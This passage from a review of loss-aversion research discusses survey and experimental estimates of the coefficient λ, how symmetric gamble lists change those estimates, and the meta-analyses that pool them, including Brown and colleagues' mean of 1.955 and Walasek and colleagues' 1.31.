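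λ is the gain divided by the smallest loss a person refused. Among the car buyers it averaged only 1.12, and 52% refused to risk €5 to win €6. In the American surveys the averages ranged from 3.3 to 3.7, with a median of 2. Only 14% would risk $15 to win $20, and 25% would risk $50 to win $100.

More than 3,000 of the Americans were millionaires, and they answered similarly, with 21% willing to risk the $15 and 22% the $50. This is evidence against the idea that people refuse such bets because of the curvature of utility over total wealth, since losing $50 makes almost no difference to a millionaire's wealth.

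Older people were more loss averse in every sample. In the American surveys, someone one standard deviation older had a λ about 0.16 standard deviations higher, or 0.18 after Mrkva and colleagues adjusted for 27 other characteristics such as income and retirement. Less educated people also had a higher λ, but that difference disappeared after the same adjustment.

Mrkva and colleagues compared the discount car buyers would need to accept a car without a feature with the amount they would pay to add it. Knowledge mattered most when it was about that feature. Buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy had a smaller gap between the two amounts for fuel economy, but not for comfort or safety. Mrkva and colleagues infer that people without settled preferences form them while answering, and tend to think about the loss first. They defend loss aversion, but on their account the situation partly produces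 it.

### Reruns with symmetric lists

Zeif and Yechiam noticed that most losses in these lists are smaller than the gain. In the $100 list none is larger, so someone who prefers risk has no chance to show it. They gave the $100 list and the €6 list (with amounts in dollars) to 400 people online, and again found apparent loss aversion. Then they ran five studies with 2,001 people in which the losses were spread evenly above and below the gain and the bets came in random order.

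The random switching column in the table below gives the calculated average λ of people who stop accepting gambles at a random point in the list, using Zeif and Yechiam's scoring.

| List | Possible losses | Mean λ | Mean λ from random switching | Accepted a loss equal to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, win $6 | $2 to $7 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 23% |
| Original, win $100 | $10 to $100 | 2.38 | 3.40 | 7% |
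| Symmetric, win $6 | $4 to $8 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Same list, repeated | $4 to $8 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 52% |
| Same list, real money | $4 to $8 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 69% |
| Symmetric, win $40 | $20 to $60 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 35% |
| Symmetric, win $100, five losses | $25 to $175 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 27% |
| Symmetric, win $100, nine losses | $25 to $175 | 1.64 | 1.25 | 34% |

The acceptance rates are safer evidence than the coefficients. An even chance of winning or losing $6 is the same bet in every list, yet acceptance rose from 23% to 51% when the list was symmetric. Even with the original amounts, 53% of the people who saw this bet first accepted it. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 30 people, but it fits the idea that seeing the other bets discourages people from accepting this one.

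Order and wording also affected λ. In the original $6 list, λ averaged 1.59 when the losses rose steadily and 1.32 when they came in random order. In the symmetric list, λ averaged 1.00 when people accepted or rejected each bet and 0.84 when they chose between the bet and zero.

Random answers to the original $100 list give an average λ of 3.4, or 3.47 by Zeif and Yechiam's calculation, which is about what Mrkva and colleagues found. But the Americans were not answering at random. If they had been, about 40% would have risked $50 to win $100 and 20% would have risked $100. The actual shares were 25% and 4%. The average λ is a poor summary because anyone who refuses to risk even $10 gets a λ of 10.

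The symmetric lists do not remove this problem. Zeif and Yechiam conclude that λ rises from 1 or less for small amounts to an average of 1.54 at $100, but their lists also became relatively wider as the stakes rose. Refusing every bet gives a λ of 1.5 in the $6 list and 4 in the $100 lists, so random switching alone would raise the average from 0.88 to between 1.25 and 1.37. The scoring also gives zero to people who accept every bet, which is how the real-money average could fall to 0.64 even though refusing only the $8 loss gives 0.75. The stake does seem to matter, since acceptance of equal bets fell from about half at $6 to about a third at $40, but the coefficients exaggerate its effect.

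The link with age was also hard to reproduce. Zeif and Yechiam found no correlation between age and λ with either original list, and only a weak correlation in one of their later studies. The average age in their online samples was between 34 and 38, which may have made an effect of old age harder to detect.

### A symmetric scale in a German survey

Tomás Lejarraga and Ruben Arslan are studying this question using the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), a long-running household survey. In its 2022 *Loss Aversion* module, SOEP asked 1,200 people several coin-flip questions to study how loss aversion varies with age and whether it predicts anything important in their lives. *Loss Aversion Using A Symmetric Scale* followed in 2023. Lejarraga and Arslan consider the standard scale biased because it is more likely to exaggerate loss aversion than to understate it, and they plan to compare the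 new answers with earlier ones. SOEP scheduled the data for release around April 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

The comparison should show how much the scale affects answers in a broad population, but it will be less informative about the true level of loss aversion. Random errors may cancel on a symmetric scale, but every list gives people a context for judging amounts. If they judge amounts by their rank in the list, a symmetric scale pulls λ towards 1, just as Tom and colleagues' list pulls it towards 2.

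### A badly measured trait or a product of the task

In Rakow and colleagues' experiment, changing the other bets in the list raised the acceptance rate for the same bet from 30% to 66%. Random measurement error would blur the differences between people, but it would not change how often a group accepts the same bet. The task must therefore have changed the choices themselves, as well as the precision of λ, so poor measurement of a stable trait cannot fully explain these results.

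But individual coefficients were also somewhat consistent across the two sessions of the same experiment. They correlated at 0.30, or 0.36 after adjusting for the conditions people had been in. A person's earlier λ explained 12% of the variation in the later one beyond what the other predictors explained, compared with 8% for the current ranges. The correlation between people's ranks was only 0.16 and not significant, so a few people with unusual coefficients may account for much of this consistency.

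Walasek, Mullett and Stewart are more pessimistic about the reliability of λ. They randomly split choices from a 2012 experiment by Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur into two halves and estimated each person's λ separately in each half. People who ranked near the middle in one half could rank almost anywhere in the other. Yet Rakow and colleagues cite the same experiment for a correlation of about 0.5 over time. So the estimated reliability of λ seems to depend heavily on which choices and model a researcher uses.

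The evidence that loss aversion is a trait is stronger if the measure predicts behaviour outside the task. Chapman and Snowberg report that their measure of attitudes to gains and losses was about as stable over time as measures of risk aversion, and better at predicting behaviour outside their survey. People more tolerant of losses gambled more and held more of their assets in stocks. Mrkva and colleagues found much weaker links. People whose λ was one standard deviation higher held a share of their wealth in bonds that was only 0.04 standard deviations higher, and their share in stocks did not differ significantly.

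The evidence fits a modest individual tendency toward loss aversion that the task can strengthen, hide or occasionally reverse. A researcher who gives everyone the same list of gambles can still learn something about who is more cautious, but the group's average λ depends on the list as well as the group. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart obtained a λ of 1.31 by pooling earlier studies, so their estimate also averages over the lists those studies used.

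## Pooled estimates across studies

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's 1.31 is well below the best-known pooled estimate of λ. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles dating from 1992 to 2017 and obtained a mean λ of 1.955. They estimated a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102, which excludes both 1.31 and the original 2.25.

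Brown and colleagues set out to include every empirical paper that estimates a coefficient of loss aversion (λ). Their database search in the summer of 2017 returned 1,547 papers. They discarded 833 based on titles and abstracts, read the other 714, and asked for more on a mailing list of experimental economists. The 150 they kept include laboratory experiments, surveys, studies of stock prices and television game shows, and an experiment with capuchin monkeys. They left out papers that compared buying and selling prices without estimating λ, because calculating it would have required adding their own assumptions to other people's work.

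### How the model averages

Two estimates of λ can differ because of sampling error or because the studies measured different things. In the simplest model, each reported λ varies around a true value for that estimate with variance se², where se is the standard error, and the true values vary around the overall mean with variance τ². An estimate's weight in the average is then proportional to

1/(τ² + se²).

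Here τ is about 0.75, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.05 gets only 1.4 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.5, rather than the 100 times it would get if every study measured the same quantity. Sampling error accounts for less than 1% of the variance in these estimates, so the pooled figure is close to an unweighted average.

A plain average gives a lot of influence to papers that report many estimates, and some report as many as 53. Brown and colleagues therefore added a level to the model, so that each paper's estimates vary around that paper's average, and the papers' averages vary around the overall mean. In their preferred version, the papers' averages follow a log-normal distribution, which excludes negative values and has a long upper tail. Estimates within a paper follow a t-distribution, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers.

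| Model | Mean λ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No paper level, normal distribution | 1.81 | 1.74 to 1.88 |
| No paper level, log-normal distribution | 1.83 | 1.75 to 1.91 |
| Paper level, normal distribution within papers | 2.05 | 1.91 to 2.21 |
| Paper level, t-distribution within papers (preferred) | 1.96 | 1.82 to 2.10 |

The preferred model fits the reported estimates best, but the mean varies across models by almost as much as the width of the published interval.

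That interval also covers only uncertainty about the mean, and results vary much more widely across papers. The fitted distribution has a median of about 1.83, and the middle 95% of papers have underlying averages between about 0.9 and 3.75. A researcher planning a new study can expect a result in this wider range.

### Missing standard errors

Of the 607 estimates, 192 had no reported standard error, including the original estimate of 2.25. Brown and colleagues calculated four standard errors from p-values and approximated 64 from the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the individual values. The formula in their appendix multiplies this range by 1.35 and divides by the square root of the sample size. It should divide the range by 1.35 instead, because the interquartile range of a normal distribution is about 1.35 times the standard deviation. If used as printed,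 the formula makes these standard errors about 1.8 times too large.

The researchers imputed the 124 missing standard errors from λ. Where papers reported standard errors, these tended to be larger for larger coefficients, and λ explained 51% of their variance. Sample size had no significant further effect once the researchers controlled for λ.

Leaving out the imputed values changes the preferred model's estimate only from 1.955 to 1.962. The inverted formula should also matter little, because τ² is usually much larger than se² and so largely determines the weights.

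### An average of different quantities

Some of the 607 estimates are a single λ fitted to everyone's choices, while others are the mean or median of λs estimated for each person. Brown and colleagues pooled each kind separately and obtained 1.84 for the single fits, 2.40 for the means and 1.73 for the medians. In the 85 cases where a paper reported both the mean and the median for the same people, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

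A few people with very high coefficients can produce such a gap, but part of it comes from averaging ratios. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of one person who weights losses twice as much as gains and another who does the reverse. Their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two people are opposites.

The estimates also use different definitions of loss aversion. In a 2021 version of the paper, Brown and colleagues classified 522 estimates, after dropping the mean wherever they also had the median. They coded 445 (85%) as following Kahneman and Tversky. This category seems to cover any λ that multiplies the utility of losses, so it groups the 1979 comparison at every amount with the 1992 ratio at one unit of money. Another 37 use Köbberling and Wakker's slope ratio at zero, three use other definitions, and 28 give no definition.

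The remaining nine follow a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in which the reference point is what a person expected, and the feeling of gain or loss is added to the ordinary utility of the outcome. If the two parts have equal weight, a λ of 3 makes a loss count only twice as much as an equal gain, so these coefficients are on a different scale from the rest.

Whether the definitions disagree depends on the formula for utility, which Brown and colleagues coded separately.

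| Utility function | Estimates | What λ measures |
|---|---|---|
| Power, equal exponents | 190 | Loss relative to gain at every amount |
| Linear | 73 | Loss relative to gain at every amount |
| Power, separate exponents | 112 | Loss relative to gain at one unit of money |
| Exponential | 53 | Slope ratio at zero, if scaled correctly |
| Other formula | 32 | Depends on the formula |
| No formula | 16 | Depends on the index |
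| Not reported | 46 | Unknown |

For the first two rows, which make up half of the estimates, comparing totals, slopes at equal amounts or slopes at zero gives the same number, so their average has a clear meaning if the formula is right. The main problem is the 112 estimates with separate exponents, because their λ depends on the unit of money. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but include those estimates.

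They also checked whether results differed by definition and formula. Coefficients based on the slope ratio at zero were 0.25 higher than those in the Kahneman and Tversky category, with a 95% interval from 0.23 lower to 0.66 higher. Estimates with separate exponents were 0.10 lower than those with equal exponents, with an interval that also included zero. These comparisons cannot show that the definitions are interchangeable, because they compare different studies with different participants. In Cachan, the median index ranged from 0.43 to 2.54 across definitions applied to the same participants' answers.

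The pooled estimate of 1.955 is therefore best read as a forecast of the average λ that similar papers will report. This forecast is useful for deciding how many participants an experiment needs. The estimate is harder to interpret as the weight that a typical person gives to losses.

### Features that explain little of the spread

Brown and colleagues also coded the type of study, the participants, the payment, the method of questioning and the continent. In the 2021 version, all the features together explained only 14.4% of the variance between estimates. Field experiments gave coefficients about 0.55 higher than laboratory experiments, though the interval for this difference narrowly included zero. Studies with real money differed from those with imaginary money by only 0.06. This is weak evidence that using imaginary losses does not distort estimates much, because studies that pay real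 money usually also have smaller stakes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payment.

Their list of features omits the size of the stakes and the range of gains and losses on offer, although experimenters have changed people's choices considerably by varying each of them. The low figure of 14.4% therefore does not mean that the variation in λ cannot be explained.

### Whether journals favoured high estimates

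If journals were more willing to publish a λ of 2 than one of 0.9, the mean of the published estimates would be too high. Brown and colleagues looked for this publication bias by plotting the estimates against their standard errors. Without bias, imprecise estimates should scatter about equally on both sides of the mean. In the plot, many estimates are far above the mean and hardly any are far below it. But λ cannot fall below zero and has no upper limit, so some of this asymmetry would appear even if researchers published everything.

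The plot also contains a cluster of low estimates with very small standard errors. This pattern would appear if the true λ were between 0.8 and 1 and journals preferred higher values. Brown and colleagues reject that explanation because the pattern appears only where papers reported their own standard errors, and editors have no reason to be biased only towards those papers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the imputed standard errors are derived from λ, so plotting them cannot show how precision varies with λ, and only 68 estimates have approximated standard errors.

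Unpublished papers offer a more direct check for publication bias. Their coefficients were 0.25 lower than those published in economics journals, with an interval from 0.67 lower to 0.15 higher, which would put them at about 1.7. Brown and colleagues treat 1.7 as a lower bound, reasoning that the true value must lie between the published and unpublished averages. However, there were only 20 unpublished papers, all of them finished and circulated, and results that nobody wrote up could be lower still.

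Economists seem to have expected a lower number by 2019. At a conference that year, the researchers offered 50 Canadian dollars for the best guess of the mean λ in their collection before any statistical modelling. The 37 guesses averaged 1.64, while the mean of the reported estimates was 1.97.

### Why a smaller pool gives 1.31

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, collected the original choices from published experiments with mixed prospects rather than pooling published coefficients. They fitted one model to every dataset, using power utility with the same exponent for gains and losses, and obtained 19 estimates from 17 articles. The average estimate was 1.31, with a lower confidence limit of 1.1, and only six estimates showed significant loss aversion. By contrast, 305 of the 419 estimates with standard errors in Brown and colleagues'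 collection (73%) were significantly above 1.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The average of 17 papers drawn at random from the distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted would typically differ from 1.955 by about 0.18, but the actual difference is 0.64.

Zeif and Yechiam attribute the gap to differences in literatures, tasks and models. Walasek and colleagues did exclude surveys and market data, but about half of the studies in the larger collection are also laboratory experiments, and their coefficients averaged well above 1.31. The tasks also differ because Walasek and colleagues left out studies whose later questions depend on earlier answers, which are hard to fit with their method. This rule excluded the 2008 experiment by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, which found a median of 2.61. Leaving out a few high estimates would lower the average somewhat, but Brown and colleagues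 name only two papers that the rule removed.

The model may matter more, but its assumption of equal exponents cannot alone explain the low figure, because published estimates based on the same assumption are not unusually low. But the original researchers could choose which functions to fit, how to treat outliers and which λ to report. A uniform reanalysis removes those choices and gives the average a clearer meaning, though assuming equal exponents can still make a difference in curvature between gains and losses look like loss aversion.

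Comparing the published and reanalyzed coefficients for the same 17 articles would help to explain the gap. If the published coefficients average about 2, most of the gap comes from the reanalysis, but if they average about 1.3, most of it comes from the selection of studies.

### Brand choice

In 2014, Nico Neumann and Ulf Böckenholt pooled 109 estimates from 33 studies of how shoppers choose between brands. In these studies, a price above the shopper's reference price counts as a loss, and λ compares the response to such a price with the response to an equally large saving. The choices involve no gambles, so decision weights don't affect the estimates. According to Brown and colleagues, the basic model gave a λ of 1.49, and a fuller model that accounted for differences between studies gave 1.73.

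Neumann and Böckenholt averaged the logarithm of λ, which limits the influence of very high coefficients. Their estimate of 1.73 is therefore easier to compare with the median of about 1.83 implied by Brown and colleagues' model than with the mean of 1.955, and it is fairly close to that median. The two collections also overlap, because Brown and colleagues included several brand-choice studies.

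Study features explained nearly all the variation here, unlike in the larger collection. Estimates were lower when the reference price was external (such as other brands' prices on the shelf) than when it was internal (such as a price the shopper remembered). They were also lower in unpublished studies and in models that allowed for differences in shoppers' tastes and in how they decide.

David Bell and James Lattin explained in 2000 that shoppers who care a lot about price tend to buy cheap brands and get used to low prices, so more of the prices they see count as losses. Researchers who use a model with the same price sensitivity for every shopper will then find a strong response to losses and mistake it for loss aversion.

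### Pooling by age

Pooling can also help compare groups, but the results can change with the analysis, as they do for age. Gupta and Mukherjee (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion*, combined seven studies and found a small positive effect of age, with a coefficient of 0.089 and a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.169. But when they treated age as a continuous variable, using 1,103 people from five studies, loss aversion fell slightly with each year of age. When they used age categories, with 1,856 people, the effect was close to zero and not significant.

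A curved relationship could reconcile these results. Gupta and Mukherjee (2025) later analyzed five datasets with 1,120 people aged 15 to 93 in *Age-Related Differences in Loss Aversion* and found a U shape, with the lowest loss aversion at about age 51. Taken at face value, their coefficient of 0.0005 for squared age implies that λ is about 0.5 higher at age 20 than at 51, and 0.4 higher at 80. A straight line fitted to such a curve would slope down in a sample aged 20 to 60 and up in one aged 40 to 80.

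With only five datasets, though, the curve might come from differences between studies. If one study recruited mostly older people and also used a list of gambles that discouraged acceptance, the list's effect would look like an effect of age. Mrkva and colleagues linked age with loss aversion in much larger American surveys, which avoid this problem because everyone in each survey answered the same questions.

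### Curvature for losses

All these analyses pool λ but not the curvature of utility for losses. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pools this curvature and reports an average that corresponds to a power exponent of 0.71 for losses (95% interval 0.68 to 0.75) and 0.67 for gains. At 0.71, losing a second 100 adds 36% less disutility than losing the first, compared with 16% less at Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88.

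This is also more curvature than most of the trade-off studies found, perhaps partly because Imai and colleagues left out papers that measured utility without estimating probability weighting. That rule excluded some of those studies.

Exponents were about 0.25 higher in studies that used lists of sure amounts than in studies where people made separate choices between two options. This difference is almost as large as the average curvature, and would raise an exponent of 0.71 to 0.96, which is nearly linear. Prospect theory does not account for an effect of questioning method, though Imai and colleagues caution that studies using different methods may also differ in other ways.

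They also left λ out, since Brown and colleagues had already pooled it. The averages for λ and for the exponents therefore come from separate analyses and should not be combined as if they described one person. With a λ of 1.955, exponents of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, and equal decision weights, the 1992 formula implies that someone needs a possible gain of $358 to risk losing $100. Entering the amounts in cents raises that gain to $471. Tversky and Kahneman's students asked for about $202 to take the same risk.
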